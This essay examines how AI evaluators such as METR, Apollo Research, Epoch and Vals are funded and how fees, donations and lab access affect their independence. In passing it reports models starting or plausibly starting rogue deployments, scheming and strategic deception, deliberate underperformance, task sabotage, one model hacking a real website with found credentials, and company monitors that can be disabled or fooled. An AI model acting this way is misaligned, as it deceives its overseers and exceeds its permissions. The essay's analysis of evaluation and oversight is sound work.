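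Salaries came to about $4.1 million in 2024, half of what METR spent. In her post, Barnes explained that METR needs expensive staff because the labs' arguments for the safety of their models depend more and more on details of how they trained them. METR therefore has to hire researchers who might otherwise work at a lab. In 2024 the most that METR itself paid any of the staff listed in its filing was about $244,000. More recently it has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top labs, but as a nonprofit METR has no shares to offer.

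When Barnes wrote her post, she thought fundraising limited recruitment to some degree. She later told Business Insider that METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers, for lack of talent rather than money. METR had around 35 employees then, and CNBC put it at fewer than 50 in October 2026. Even if all 50 earned the highest advertised salary, base pay would cost about $25 million a year, and $71 million would cover it for almost three years. Money therefore doesn't seem to be METR's main constraint at present.

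Baselines, the measured times humans take to complete METR's tasks, could change this, because the tasks have to get longer as models improve. Suppose a contractor costs $100 an hour, half of all attempts fail, and METR wants times from three successful attempts at each task. It would then need six attempts per task.

| Length of task | Cost of baselines for one task | Cost for 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
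| 8 hours | $4,800 | $240,000 |
| 40 hours | $24,000 | $1.2 million |
| 160 hours (about a month's work) | $96,000 | $4.8 million |

The rates are hypothetical, and some contractors who fail would give up early, which would save money. But the cost rises in proportion to task length, so if models' time horizons double, timing humans on tasks at the limit of the models' ability costs roughly twice as much. Baselines for 50 month-long tasks would use up nearly all of the $5 million that METR wanted for a whole area of work in 2026, before paying the staff who write the tasks.

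METR can save money by estimating how long tasks take, as it already does for most of its longest ones, but this makes its results less certain. It can also use tasks that take people a long time but are easy to check. METR and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, built a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can do versions of this that would take people weeks. This approach won't work for tasks that depend on strategic judgment, where METR found agents considerably weaker.

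Measurement is labour-intensive in other ways too. METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, has 11 contributors, a large group for an organisation of that size, and an appendix on estimating difficulty and human baselines. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

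METR also spends money on engineering and security. It built Hawk, a platform for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, and released it for anyone to use. At least one government unit uses Hawk, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR hired some of its best infrastructure contractors permanently, and it uses outside security consultants.

### Work without a customer

Donations are particularly useful for work that no single company has much reason to buy, such as the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. For that report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to see whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without the knowledge or permission of anyone at the company. It used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure.

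METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept it going if the company had seriously tried to shut it down. A lab might pay to learn this about its own agents, but it has much less reason to pay for a public report that also covers its competitors.

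The same is true of METR's research on programmers. In a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks, METR found that the developers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A company that sells such tools would have been very unlikely to commission this trial. METR has since started a larger study with around 40 developers.

Some of METR's other work is closer to a service for one company. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and its attacks on Anthropic's monitoring systems help the company directly. The public benefits too, but Anthropic could easily have paid for this work. METR used donations instead because it wanted to be free to criticise what it found.

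### Free tokens

METR's spending understates the cost of its work, because the labs supply a lot of computing for free. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* says that METR gets free credits "in exchange for helping to test their models", which makes the credits sound rather like a fee.

Whether free tokens amount to a fee depends on what METR uses them for. If METR uses OpenAI's tokens to test OpenAI's latest model, it gains little except the means to do the job, like an accountant given a desk in the client's office. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and Barnes wrote that several labs provide them even when METR isn't evaluating anything. That saves METR money, so it is more like a donation.

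At least one published figure shows what tokens can be worth. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of free credits, equal to about 5% of METR's total spending in 2024. A full year's tokens are presumably worth more, but one unusual investigation is too little to base an annual estimate on. The credits probably also cost OpenAI less than their list price, and the investigators might have used fewer if they had been paying.

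METR could buy more of its tokens. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave Epoch $600,000 specifically for its compute budget. With $71 million in commitments, METR can probably afford to pay for the public models it uses in everyday research. It could then accept free tokens only for testing unreleased models, which it can't buy. This would make METR's claim to take nothing of value from the labs much closer to true.

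In October 2026 Anthropic also gave six METR employees company hardware and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. That support is unlikely to sway anyone. METR's need for access to the labs' models is a more serious source of pressure, and no donor can remove that need.

### Do the donors have interests of their own?

Critics suspect METR's donors of two opposite biases. According to Infobae, several of its main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into research on AI risks. Those funders may therefore welcome alarming results. Other critics think some of the money ultimately depends on Anthropic's success, which would give the donors a reason to want reassuring results.

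The Substack writer Kevin Bass made the second accusation in September 2026, in a post that drew nearly five million views. He claimed that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose Anthropic shares help fund the Good Ventures Foundation and Coefficient Giving. Protos reported the claim without checking it.

Parts of the story have some support. Forbes reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. It later reported that the donated stake was no more than 0.8% of the company and could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in the couple's foundation and brought them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. A commenter also pointed out that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded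 Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, the sister of Anthropic's chief executive.

The link to METR is the weakest part of the accusation. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. But the list is incomplete, and it includes pooled funds, which combine money from donors METR doesn't name. METR could settle much of this by publishing the amounts and sources of its larger gifts, including the original donors for money from pooled funds.

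Moskovitz's reply doesn't fully deal with the conflict either. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away if Anthropic does well, even if nobody gains personally. A 1% fall in the value of a $7 billion holding would cost it $70 million, about as much as METR raised in those six months. But this could influence a report only if the foundation gave METR significant funding and then pressured it, or if METR softened its findings unasked. Protos offers no evidence that either has happened.

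METR's published work fits neither accusation well. When it reviewed Anthropic's arguments about automated research, it found serious weaknesses in one case and concluded that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in the other. It also published the finding that developers overestimate AI tools, which undercut claims of rapid progress. These examples can't rule out subtler effects, such as a preference for studying some risks over others. Donors can influence an evaluator most easily by choosing which projects to fund, which doesn't require anyone to alter a report.

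### Could other evaluators do the same?

Apollo Research found it hard to raise money from donors. In its *18-month update* (2024), it wrote that it was still looking for long-term commitments of at least $1 million a year. It had kept about nine months of funding in reserve and wanted never to have less than six. Its leaders were spending so much time on fundraising that their technical work and management had suffered. Apollo also wanted to pay "less uncompetitive salaries", although every first-choice candidate it had offered a job in the previous six months had accepted.

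Apollo had these difficulties even though it had just tested OpenAI's o1 before release and Time and The Times had covered the results. It already had some income from contracts with governments and labs, so its case doesn't show how an evaluator that refused all such money would have fared, though presumably worse. Apollo later turned to fees and investors for most of its income.

METR has advantages that a new evaluator would struggle to match. Its time-horizon chart is well known outside the field, including on Wall Street. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named METR as a suitable organisation when he called for outside evaluators inside the labs. A donor who wants to fund evaluation but can't judge the technical work will probably choose the best-known organisation. Small donors may not cover any shortfall. One reader who replied to Barnes's appeal admired METR but doubted that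 individuals should fund it, because large grantmakers can readily fund a charity like METR but often can't fund advocacy groups.

Epoch has also raised a lot from donations, and unlike METR it publishes the date and size of nearly every gift of $70,000 or more. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $50 million in such gifts since 2022. About $48 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving, including a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. The total leaves out small donations, fees, and one grant from Schmidt Sciences for which Epoch gives no amount. Even so, Epoch depends more on Coefficient than an evaluator with five equal clients would depend on any one of them, though Coefficient, unlike those clients, doesn't make the models being tested.

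Relying heavily on one funder can be a problem even if the funder never interferes. A foundation may change its priorities or lose money in the stock market, and the evaluator would then have to replace the funding quickly or lay off staff. Epoch keeps part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that they would gain value when its work mattered most. Such holdings would give an evaluator more to spend if AI advanced quickly, but they also give an organisation that reports on AI companies a financial interest in how those companies do, which METR's rule on employee donations was presumably meant to avoid.

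Philanthropists probably have enough money to fund a larger field. If 20 evaluators each needed $15 million a year, the total would be $300 million a year, or about 3% of the $10.1 billion in assets that Good Ventures alone reported. But most of the field would then depend on one couple's foundation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". A few wealthy donors can fund the field for some time, but they can stop whenever they like.

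Donations also raise the question of who ought to pay. Epoch takes money from labs, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, for some of its work, and insists on full editorial independence over what it publishes. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it isn't "inadvertently subsidising the work of our partners". METR's donors subsidise the labs, at least when METR reviews a company's own risk report or tests its monitoring. METR and other nonprofits also planned to use their own funding to put evaluators inside Anthropic, so charitable donors would pay for some inspections of a company that already pays Accenture for others.

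## Can an evaluator charge the labs and stay independent?

Apollo Research thinks labs should pay for tests of their own models. Under its published norms, it will generally ask for fair market value until the field has matured enough for another way of paying to look promising.

There are good reasons to charge the labs. Testing is part of the cost of developing a risky product, and it seems odd for charities to cover that cost for some of the world's best-funded companies. Fees also spare an evaluator the constant fundraising that Apollo found damaging in 2024. In Gujarat, where plants paid auditors less than a proper audit cost, the auditors seem to have skipped many of the measurements.

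"Fair market value" is hard to determine here, though. A market price normally comes from many buyers and sellers, but only a handful of labs buy tests for scheming, and Apollo has few competitors. Apollo doesn't publish its fees, so outsiders can't tell whether they just cover the cost of the work or include a large profit. This matters because an evaluator that earns too little may skimp on the work, and one that earns a lot has more to lose by annoying the client.

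An evaluator can probably charge labs and still report honestly on them. But Apollo's published rules do little about its interest in being hired again, and they don't mention the newer problem that Apollo now sells software as well as evaluations.

### Apollo's four rules

Apollo has published four conflict-of-interest rules, which it describes as some details of an internal policy. The table compares them with the earlier condition that softening a report pays when *pR* > *qL*.

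| Apollo's rule | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No pay that depends on the outcome | Lowers *R*, the value of future work, by ruling out a premium for leniency | The lab can still hire someone else next time |
| No separate grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate | Lowers *R* by keeping out lab money that isn't payment for a particular job | Repeat contracts, and possibly sales of software |
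| Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of its evaluation | Removes the private gains of individual staff, such as those who own a lab's shares | Apollo's own interest in keeping the client |
| No work that would misrepresent Apollo's research or results | Commits Apollo to refuse even when softening would pay | Apollo decides for itself what counts as misrepresentation |

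These rules do little to reduce *p*, the extra chance of losing the client after a harsh report. They also do little to raise *q*, the chance of exposure, because Apollo hasn't appointed anyone outside to check that it follows them. They are still worth having because they ban bonuses for favourable results, and a lab can't get round the ban by calling the bonus a research grant. Such a bonus would be a much cruder temptation than the hope of another contract.

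The recusal rule may restrict Apollo's staffing more than it appears to. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some of the people with the right technical skills will come from AI companies, and that they usually can't sell their shares for some time after leaving. Apollo may therefore have to keep the people who know a lab best away from that lab's models. A large accounting firm can easily find a replacement, but an evaluator with only a few specialists in scheming may not be able to.

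Koivula and Tlaie also list two risks that Apollo's published rules don't cover. Staff may hope for a job at a company they are evaluating, and an evaluator may come to rely on regular contracts from one company. The second risk looks fairly serious for Apollo. Of the 16 system-card assessments on its list, 12 are of OpenAI's models, three of Anthropic's and one of Meta's. Apollo doesn't say what it earned from each, and some of the early ones may have been unpaid, so the counts are only a rough guide to its income. But if OpenAI accounts for about three-quarters of Apollo's evaluation fees, losing it would hurt far more than losing one of five equal clients.

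### How labs have responded to bad news

Apollo Research appears willing to report unfavorable findings about its clients. In May 2025 it reported that an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Anthropic still had Apollo test Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months later. Apollo found evidence that this model had underperformed on purpose, and Anthropic then had it test Opus 4.6.

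OpenAI has also kept returning to Apollo. In December 2024, Apollo found that OpenAI's o1 was capable of basic scheming and had used it as a strategy. In April 2025, it found that o3 and o4-mini sometimes sabotaged tasks or hid their abilities when this served their goals. If a harsh finding made either lab much more likely to drop Apollo, there should be some sign of it by now. So *p* may be fairly low in practice, at least for findings that a lab can publish with a new model without delaying its release.

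There are reasons to be cautious about this record. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6, and its list has included no later Anthropic model, although Anthropic has released several. Apollo may not have wanted to repeat a kind of test it no longer found informative, or Anthropic may have preferred other evaluators, and the list doesn't show which.

Apollo's recent findings on OpenAI's models have also been mild. It judged GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to be roughly comparable to earlier models or not substantially riskier. Those judgments may be correct, but if each model is slightly riskier than the one before, comparing each one with recent models can make them all look acceptable.

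Apollo has argued in public with OpenAI, its most frequent client. In December 2026, during a pilot in which Apollo's staff were working inside OpenAI, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI wasn't giving evaluators the access it had promised. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI offered, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). It isn't clear whether OpenAI pays for the pilot, but the dispute suggests that pleasing OpenAI isn't Apollo's first priority.

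### From charity to company

Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, mainly so that it could grow. It wrote that demand for its evaluations and research was rising quickly, and that it would struggle to meet it at scale as a nonprofit. It expects frontier AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape that market.

The company then raised money in a seed round, a start-up's first substantial sale of shares. The venture capital firm 50Y led the round, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo didn't announce the amount. It said that the money was for building products, that the investors supported its mission, and that philanthropy would keep funding part of its governance work and some of its research.

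Shareholders create pressure that donors generally don't, because investors normally hope the company will grow and its shares will gain value. A donor can be satisfied with a careful report that wins Apollo no new business. Even investors who care about the mission may disagree with Apollo's researchers about how much income to give up for it.

Apollo's main safeguard is to reserve some board seats as "mission seats". The directors who hold them must be independent of Apollo and its funders, and they have a special mandate that lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first to hold one is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI development. One of the board's three seats is a mission seat, and a second will be reserved if the board grows to six.

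Kokotajlo can therefore raise an objection, but the other two directors could outvote him unless he has a veto, which Apollo hasn't mentioned. He probably has the most influence over large strategic choices, such as whether to drop research that brings in no money. A board member is much less likely to notice that someone has toned down a paragraph in a report to a lab. Apollo said it was still working on further governance mechanisms.

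The change also raised a question about who owned research that donors had paid for. Open Philanthropy, for example, had supported Apollo since June 2023, before it recommended the $2.2 million grant. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to move into the company, and the company then bought it from the nonprofit at that value. The nonprofit is to spend what remains on the same mission, perhaps by supporting other work on evaluation. This seems a reasonable way to avoid handing the donors' money to the investors, though Apollo hasn't said what it paid.

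### Selling the monitor as well as the test

Apollo's first product is Watcher, which monitors coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with some independence). One part, Watcher Live, blocks an agent's undesirable actions as they happen or redirects the agent. Another, Watcher Analyze, lets a company review its agents' past actions and find out why something went wrong. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a research group and a product group on the monitoring team, which share their findings with each other.

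Apollo said in January that it would give priority to selling its tools to companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, and would adapt the tools for a broader market later. Those priority customers could include the labs that Apollo evaluates.

A sale to one of those labs would raise *R*, because a harsh report could then cost Apollo a software contract as well as the next evaluation. Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron created the same kind of conflict, and Koivula and Tlaie cite it as a warning.

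It could also leave Apollo evaluating its own work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas that its team will examine inside OpenAI, including whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its developers' control. If a lab used Watcher for part of that detection, Apollo would be judging a product it had sold.

Sales to the labs' customers cause a different problem. A bank that uses coding agents from OpenAI or Anthropic has more reason to buy Watcher if it has read that such agents deceive people, so Apollo could profit from an alarming report as well as from a reassuring one that pleased a lab. These opposing incentives may not cancel out, because Apollo might be tempted to go easy on the model a client was launching and exaggerate the dangers of AI agents in general.

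Product sales could also make Apollo more independent. Suppose an evaluator earns $8 million a year, all of it from labs, with $6 million coming from one of them. Losing that client would cost it three-quarters of its income. If it also sold $16 million of software to banks and hospitals, losing the client would cost it only a quarter. This works only if most of the software goes to companies other than the labs. Watcher presumably also has to work with the labs' own agents, so Apollo might still need the labs' cooperation.

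Apollo has answered only part of this question. It keeps the product arm separate from its research organisation, though the monitoring team has researchers of its own, and it has mission directors to protect its purpose. Its published rule against outside money covers grants and investments but includes nothing about sales, and Apollo didn't say in its announcement of the new company whether the company may sell Watcher to a lab Apollo evaluates. The unpublished part of its conflict policy may cover this. Apollo could adopt a simple public rule that it sells monitoring to anyone except the labs whose models it tests. Apollo would lose some prominent early customers, but the rule would remove its closest resemblance to Andersen.

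In May, Apollo said that its scheming research had moved towards understanding how scheming arises, and that evaluations were now the second priority because tests of today's models can't show what the next generation will do. It still calls evaluation campaigns central to that research. This is sensible science, but a lab's customers may not realise that the evaluator named in a system card now thinks other work matters more.

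### Vals AI and Irregular

Vals AI is much more openly commercial. Its benchmarks measure how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Series A*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited its results in documents released with their models. Businesses use the results to choose a model, and Vals sells a tool that turns a company's own code into a custom benchmark. It has also supported the US Department of Commerce.

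Labs pay Vals to test their models. According to Inc. Russia, Vals chief executive Rayan Krishnan compares this to the SAT, the American university entrance exam. Students pay the College Board, which runs the exam, and universities still generally trust the scores.

The comparison with the College Board supports the idea that the person being tested can pay. But the College Board has so many customers that it has no reason to please any one student, whereas only a few companies make frontier models. Labs also use Vals's results to find and fix their models' weaknesses, so they are buying something like tutoring as well as an exam. Vals keeps its test questions private, as METR does with some of its tasks, and this makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

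Vals has a strong reason to be accurate because businesses also use its rankings. If it overrated a model's legal research, law firms would probably find out within weeks of using the model. If an evaluator wrongly cleared a model of scheming, the mistake might take longer to come to light, or never do so. Vals's success is therefore decent evidence that labs can pay for honest tests of ordinary performance, but much weaker evidence that they can pay for honest tests for rare and dangerous behaviour.

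Vals raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacra's *Vals AI* also lists a $5 million seed round from April 2024, for a total of $45 million. Krishnan wrote that revenue had grown to eight times the total for all of 2025, though he gave no amount, and the company had only about 25 staff. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so the lead investor owns part of two companies whose models Vals ranks, a conflict that a rule about fees wouldn't address.

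Irregular tests how well AI models can hack, often with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find hidden information. It has worked with several labs, and OpenAI lists Irregular's assessment of GPT-5 among the outside work published after OpenAI's review. In September 2025, Irregular announced an $80 million investment round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. The prices it charges labs for evaluations aren't public.

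### When the tests themselves went wrong

In July 2026 Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a test. The models were supposed to attack a fictional target without internet access, but Irregular had set up the test environment wrongly and they could get online. The target's invented name happened to match the website's domain, and the model apparently treated the site as part of the exercise. It also used login details that it found there. Irregular reported related incidents with other labs' models in the same environment (OpenAI, 2026).

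Commercial pressure may be part of the cause, since a company that gets a fixed fee saves money by building its test environment quickly, and a client in a hurry may not ask many questions about it. But the UK AI Security Institute, which runs on public money, had similar trouble that same month. It had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It had told them which simulated networks they could attack, but not clearly what they could do on the open internet. The institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another lab's models.

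OpenAI's internal testing had already led to the far more serious attack on Hugging Face. So within a few weeks a commercial evaluator, a government institute and a lab had each lost control of a test. Three cases can't show whether fees make such failures more or less likely, and their causes differed somewhat. Models had become good enough at hacking that mistakes in the set-up had real consequences. These incidents are a good reason to inspect evaluators' security, whoever pays them.

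### What OpenAI offers its assessors

OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company may pay them directly, cover their use of its models with API credits, or do both. It says that no payment depends on the results, which matches Apollo's rule. OpenAI says it offers compensation because evaluation needs to be well funded and sustainable.

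By this definition, free credits are payment. METR accepts credits but says it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, so the two organisations use the word differently. An assessor described as "unpaid" may still have received something of value.

An evaluator may not be free to say what a lab pays it. OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its contracts, which treat the terms of the agreement as confidential. An evaluator that signed this version would need OpenAI's permission to reveal its fee. OpenAI has let some evaluators describe their terms, so it may well agree if asked, but it would be better for the contract to make disclosure the default.

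OpenAI's later playbook for evaluators, published in May 2026, recommends that reports describe the model, the tools, the number of attempts and the cost of running the test, but doesn't recommend saying who paid the evaluator. Financial support is at least as easy to report as most of those items, and readers need no technical knowledge to see why it matters.

### FrontierMath

Secrecy about funding did a lot of damage in the case of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in November 2024. Dozens of mathematicians had written for it, and Epoch kept nearly all the problems private. The launch materials didn't mention that OpenAI had paid for the work.

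OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems in Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, and it could see most of the questions and their solutions. On 20 December 2024 it announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on the benchmark, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper at about the same time. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role when they contributed.

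Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some contributors that a lab was providing money, but it hadn't done so consistently or named the lab. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Some might have refused to write problems for OpenAI, but they couldn't make that choice without knowing it was involved.

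Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Nobody has shown it broke this promise. But a lab that can read a benchmark's problems can learn which skills its model lacks, even without training on them, and it can decide when to announce a score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed OpenAI's result but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it ran its own test.

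The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The earlier figure could still have been honest, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI may have given its version more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems in the meantime. If OpenAI had not owned the benchmark, the difference would probably have looked like an ordinary technical discrepancy.

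A ban on pay that depends on results would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI was paying for the problems and presumably owed the money whatever its models scored. Epoch needed the right to name its funder from the start and a set of questions the funder couldn't study. Epoch promised to be more open with contributors, published the terms of OpenAI's ownership and access, and set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. OpenAI kept the rest, so it could still study most of the questions Epoch used to compare OpenAI's models with its competitors'.

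## Can a lab control an evaluator it does not pay?

METR takes no fees from the labs, but it needs their permission to study their unreleased models. A lab that disliked one report could decline to share its next model. When METR posted a summary of its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, a reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of that test fairly well. The operational part is much harder for any evaluator to meet, because the lab owns what is being evaluated.

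### What access is worth

Softening a report for a paying client pays when *pR* > *qL*, where *R* is the value of future work. METR has no fees to lose, so *R* can be replaced with *V*, the value of future access to the lab's models and records:

*pV* > *qL*

Here *p* is how much an adverse report adds to the chance of losing that access. The other side, the expected loss from being exposed, is unchanged.

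*V* is hard to express in money, but it is clearly large for METR. METR lists 15 model evaluations. It did 12 of them in partnership with a developer, and all 12 were of OpenAI or Anthropic models. If either company stopped cooperating, METR would lose much of this work.

Access also differs from a fee in a way that favours honesty. A fee is worth the same to an evaluator after a dishonest report as after an honest one. But METR wants access largely so that it can tell the public about risks, and a softened report wastes some of what the access was for. If softening wastes a fraction *s* of the value, it pays only when

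*pV* > *sV* + *qL*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that access to one lab is worth $10 million to an evaluator. Burying a report's main conclusion would avoid a 30% risk of losing that access, which is worth $3 million. But it would waste perhaps 80% of the value of that access, or $8 million, even before counting the risk of exposure. Leaving out one unflattering detail would avoid a 5% risk, worth $500,000, and waste only 1% of the value, or $100,000. Hardly anyone would notice the omission, so the expected cost of exposure might be $50,000, and the evaluator would come out $350,000 ahead.

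So the pressure from access should lead to small concessions much more often than false verdicts. But small concessions can add up. Twenty that each waste 1% of the value of the access would together waste a fifth of it, even if each seemed sensible at the time. An evaluator also loses less by softening its public reports if it wants access for other reasons, such as doing interesting research or influencing the lab in private.

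### The terms of the Frontier Risk Report

METR's own account of the Frontier Risk Report fits this prediction quite well. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

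METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report, and no company had the right to approve it. METR sent them all a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR's main finding was that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to stop.

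These were good terms for an outside evaluator. But METR disclosed in a footnote that it had made several concessions, and that its need for strong working relationships with the companies had affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way.

The largest concession was probably that a company could leave the pilot for any reason, without public notice, until it approved non-public information for the report. Since METR wrote the private reports first, a company could apparently read METR's findings about it and then leave. Suppose six companies had joined, and the two with the worst safeguards had left after reading their private reports. METR could have published an accurate report on the other four, and readers would not have known that the sample was biased. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out.

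The right to leave could also influence METR even if no company used it. With only four participants, losing one would have badly damaged a report about the whole industry, and METR had to consider this whenever it disagreed with a company about what to publish.

Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR marked a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admitted was subjective. It said that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without any note. The report opens by stating that companies redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions. That can be true, but a reader who would have weighed the unmarked details differently cannot know they existed.

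METR had been more demanding in its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions, Anthropic's public reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and society's interest in transparency, and how important the missing parts were. This was probably easier because METR was commenting on a document that Anthropic had written and redacted, whereas in the pilot METR was negotiating over its own text.

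METR also said it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out such claims seems fairly harmless, since a careful writer with no relationship to protect would often cut them too. The high bar is more worrying because it could lead METR to accept the redaction of facts it was sure of.

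METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. Readers may have lost more from this than from the omitted claims. In its progress report for March to June 2026, METR told donors that the companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. A legislator, a customer or a researcher deciding where to work would want to know which company had the weakest monitoring. Without comparisons, that company has less reason to improve its system.

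### METR's defence

METR replies that the pilot was a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports to companies for approval. It also said that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

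This is a fairly strong defence. In the 2023 pilots METR had no formal commitments of access, and three years later four large companies let it write about their internal models without approving the text. If METR had insisted on a public exit and a mark on every redaction, one or more of them might well have refused. METR told donors that the depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. METR's published list of its own concessions is also some evidence of its independence, because an evaluator that had given up its independence would be unlikely to publish one.

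But the better terms did not carry over to METR's next evaluation of a single model. METR again needed OpenAI to approve the text when it published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, about five weeks after the Frontier Risk Report, so it can't count on keeping the concessions it wins. Perhaps labs worry less about a report that spreads its criticism over four companies than about one on a model they are about to launch.

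### Do labs punish bad reports?

Anthropic's behaviour so far suggests that an evaluator doesn't necessarily lose access after an unfavourable report. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research. METR published an updated review alongside the original. It expected Anthropic to revise its public report in the ways it had anticipated in the updated review, and promised a further review if the revision materially changed its opinion.

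Anthropic then gave METR more access. According to METR's publication list, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. It also studied Anthropic's research from August to October, and in October a METR team received access similar to an employee's. If the May review had damaged the relationship, this record should show some sign of it. So *p* may be quite low for Anthropic.

However, Anthropic may have found the May review fairly easy to tolerate, because it criticised the argument in a risk report and the public already had the model. Nobody knows how a lab would respond if METR's findings threatened to delay an important launch. Anthropic's record is also weak evidence about Google and Meta, whose models don't appear among METR's published partnership evaluations.

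A lab can also reduce an evaluator's access without appearing to punish the evaluator. It can share a model a week later, provide less data, or invite a different organisation next time. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. As more organisations become able to do the work, the labs will have more choice. That would ease the shortage of evaluators, but it might also raise *p* for any single evaluator.

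Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. Another said the two sides kept getting stuck because information that a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to the risk of its models. So a lab may ask in good faith for a redaction that removes information the public needs.

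### Control over the evidence

A lab that has no say over an evaluator's conclusions can still stop other people from checking them. METR's November report on Anthropic is the clearest example. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk, and Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had "complete independence" in forming them (ETV Bharat). METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress came from Anthropic using its own AI. But Rodriguez pointed out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had redacted most of the reasoning behind that number.

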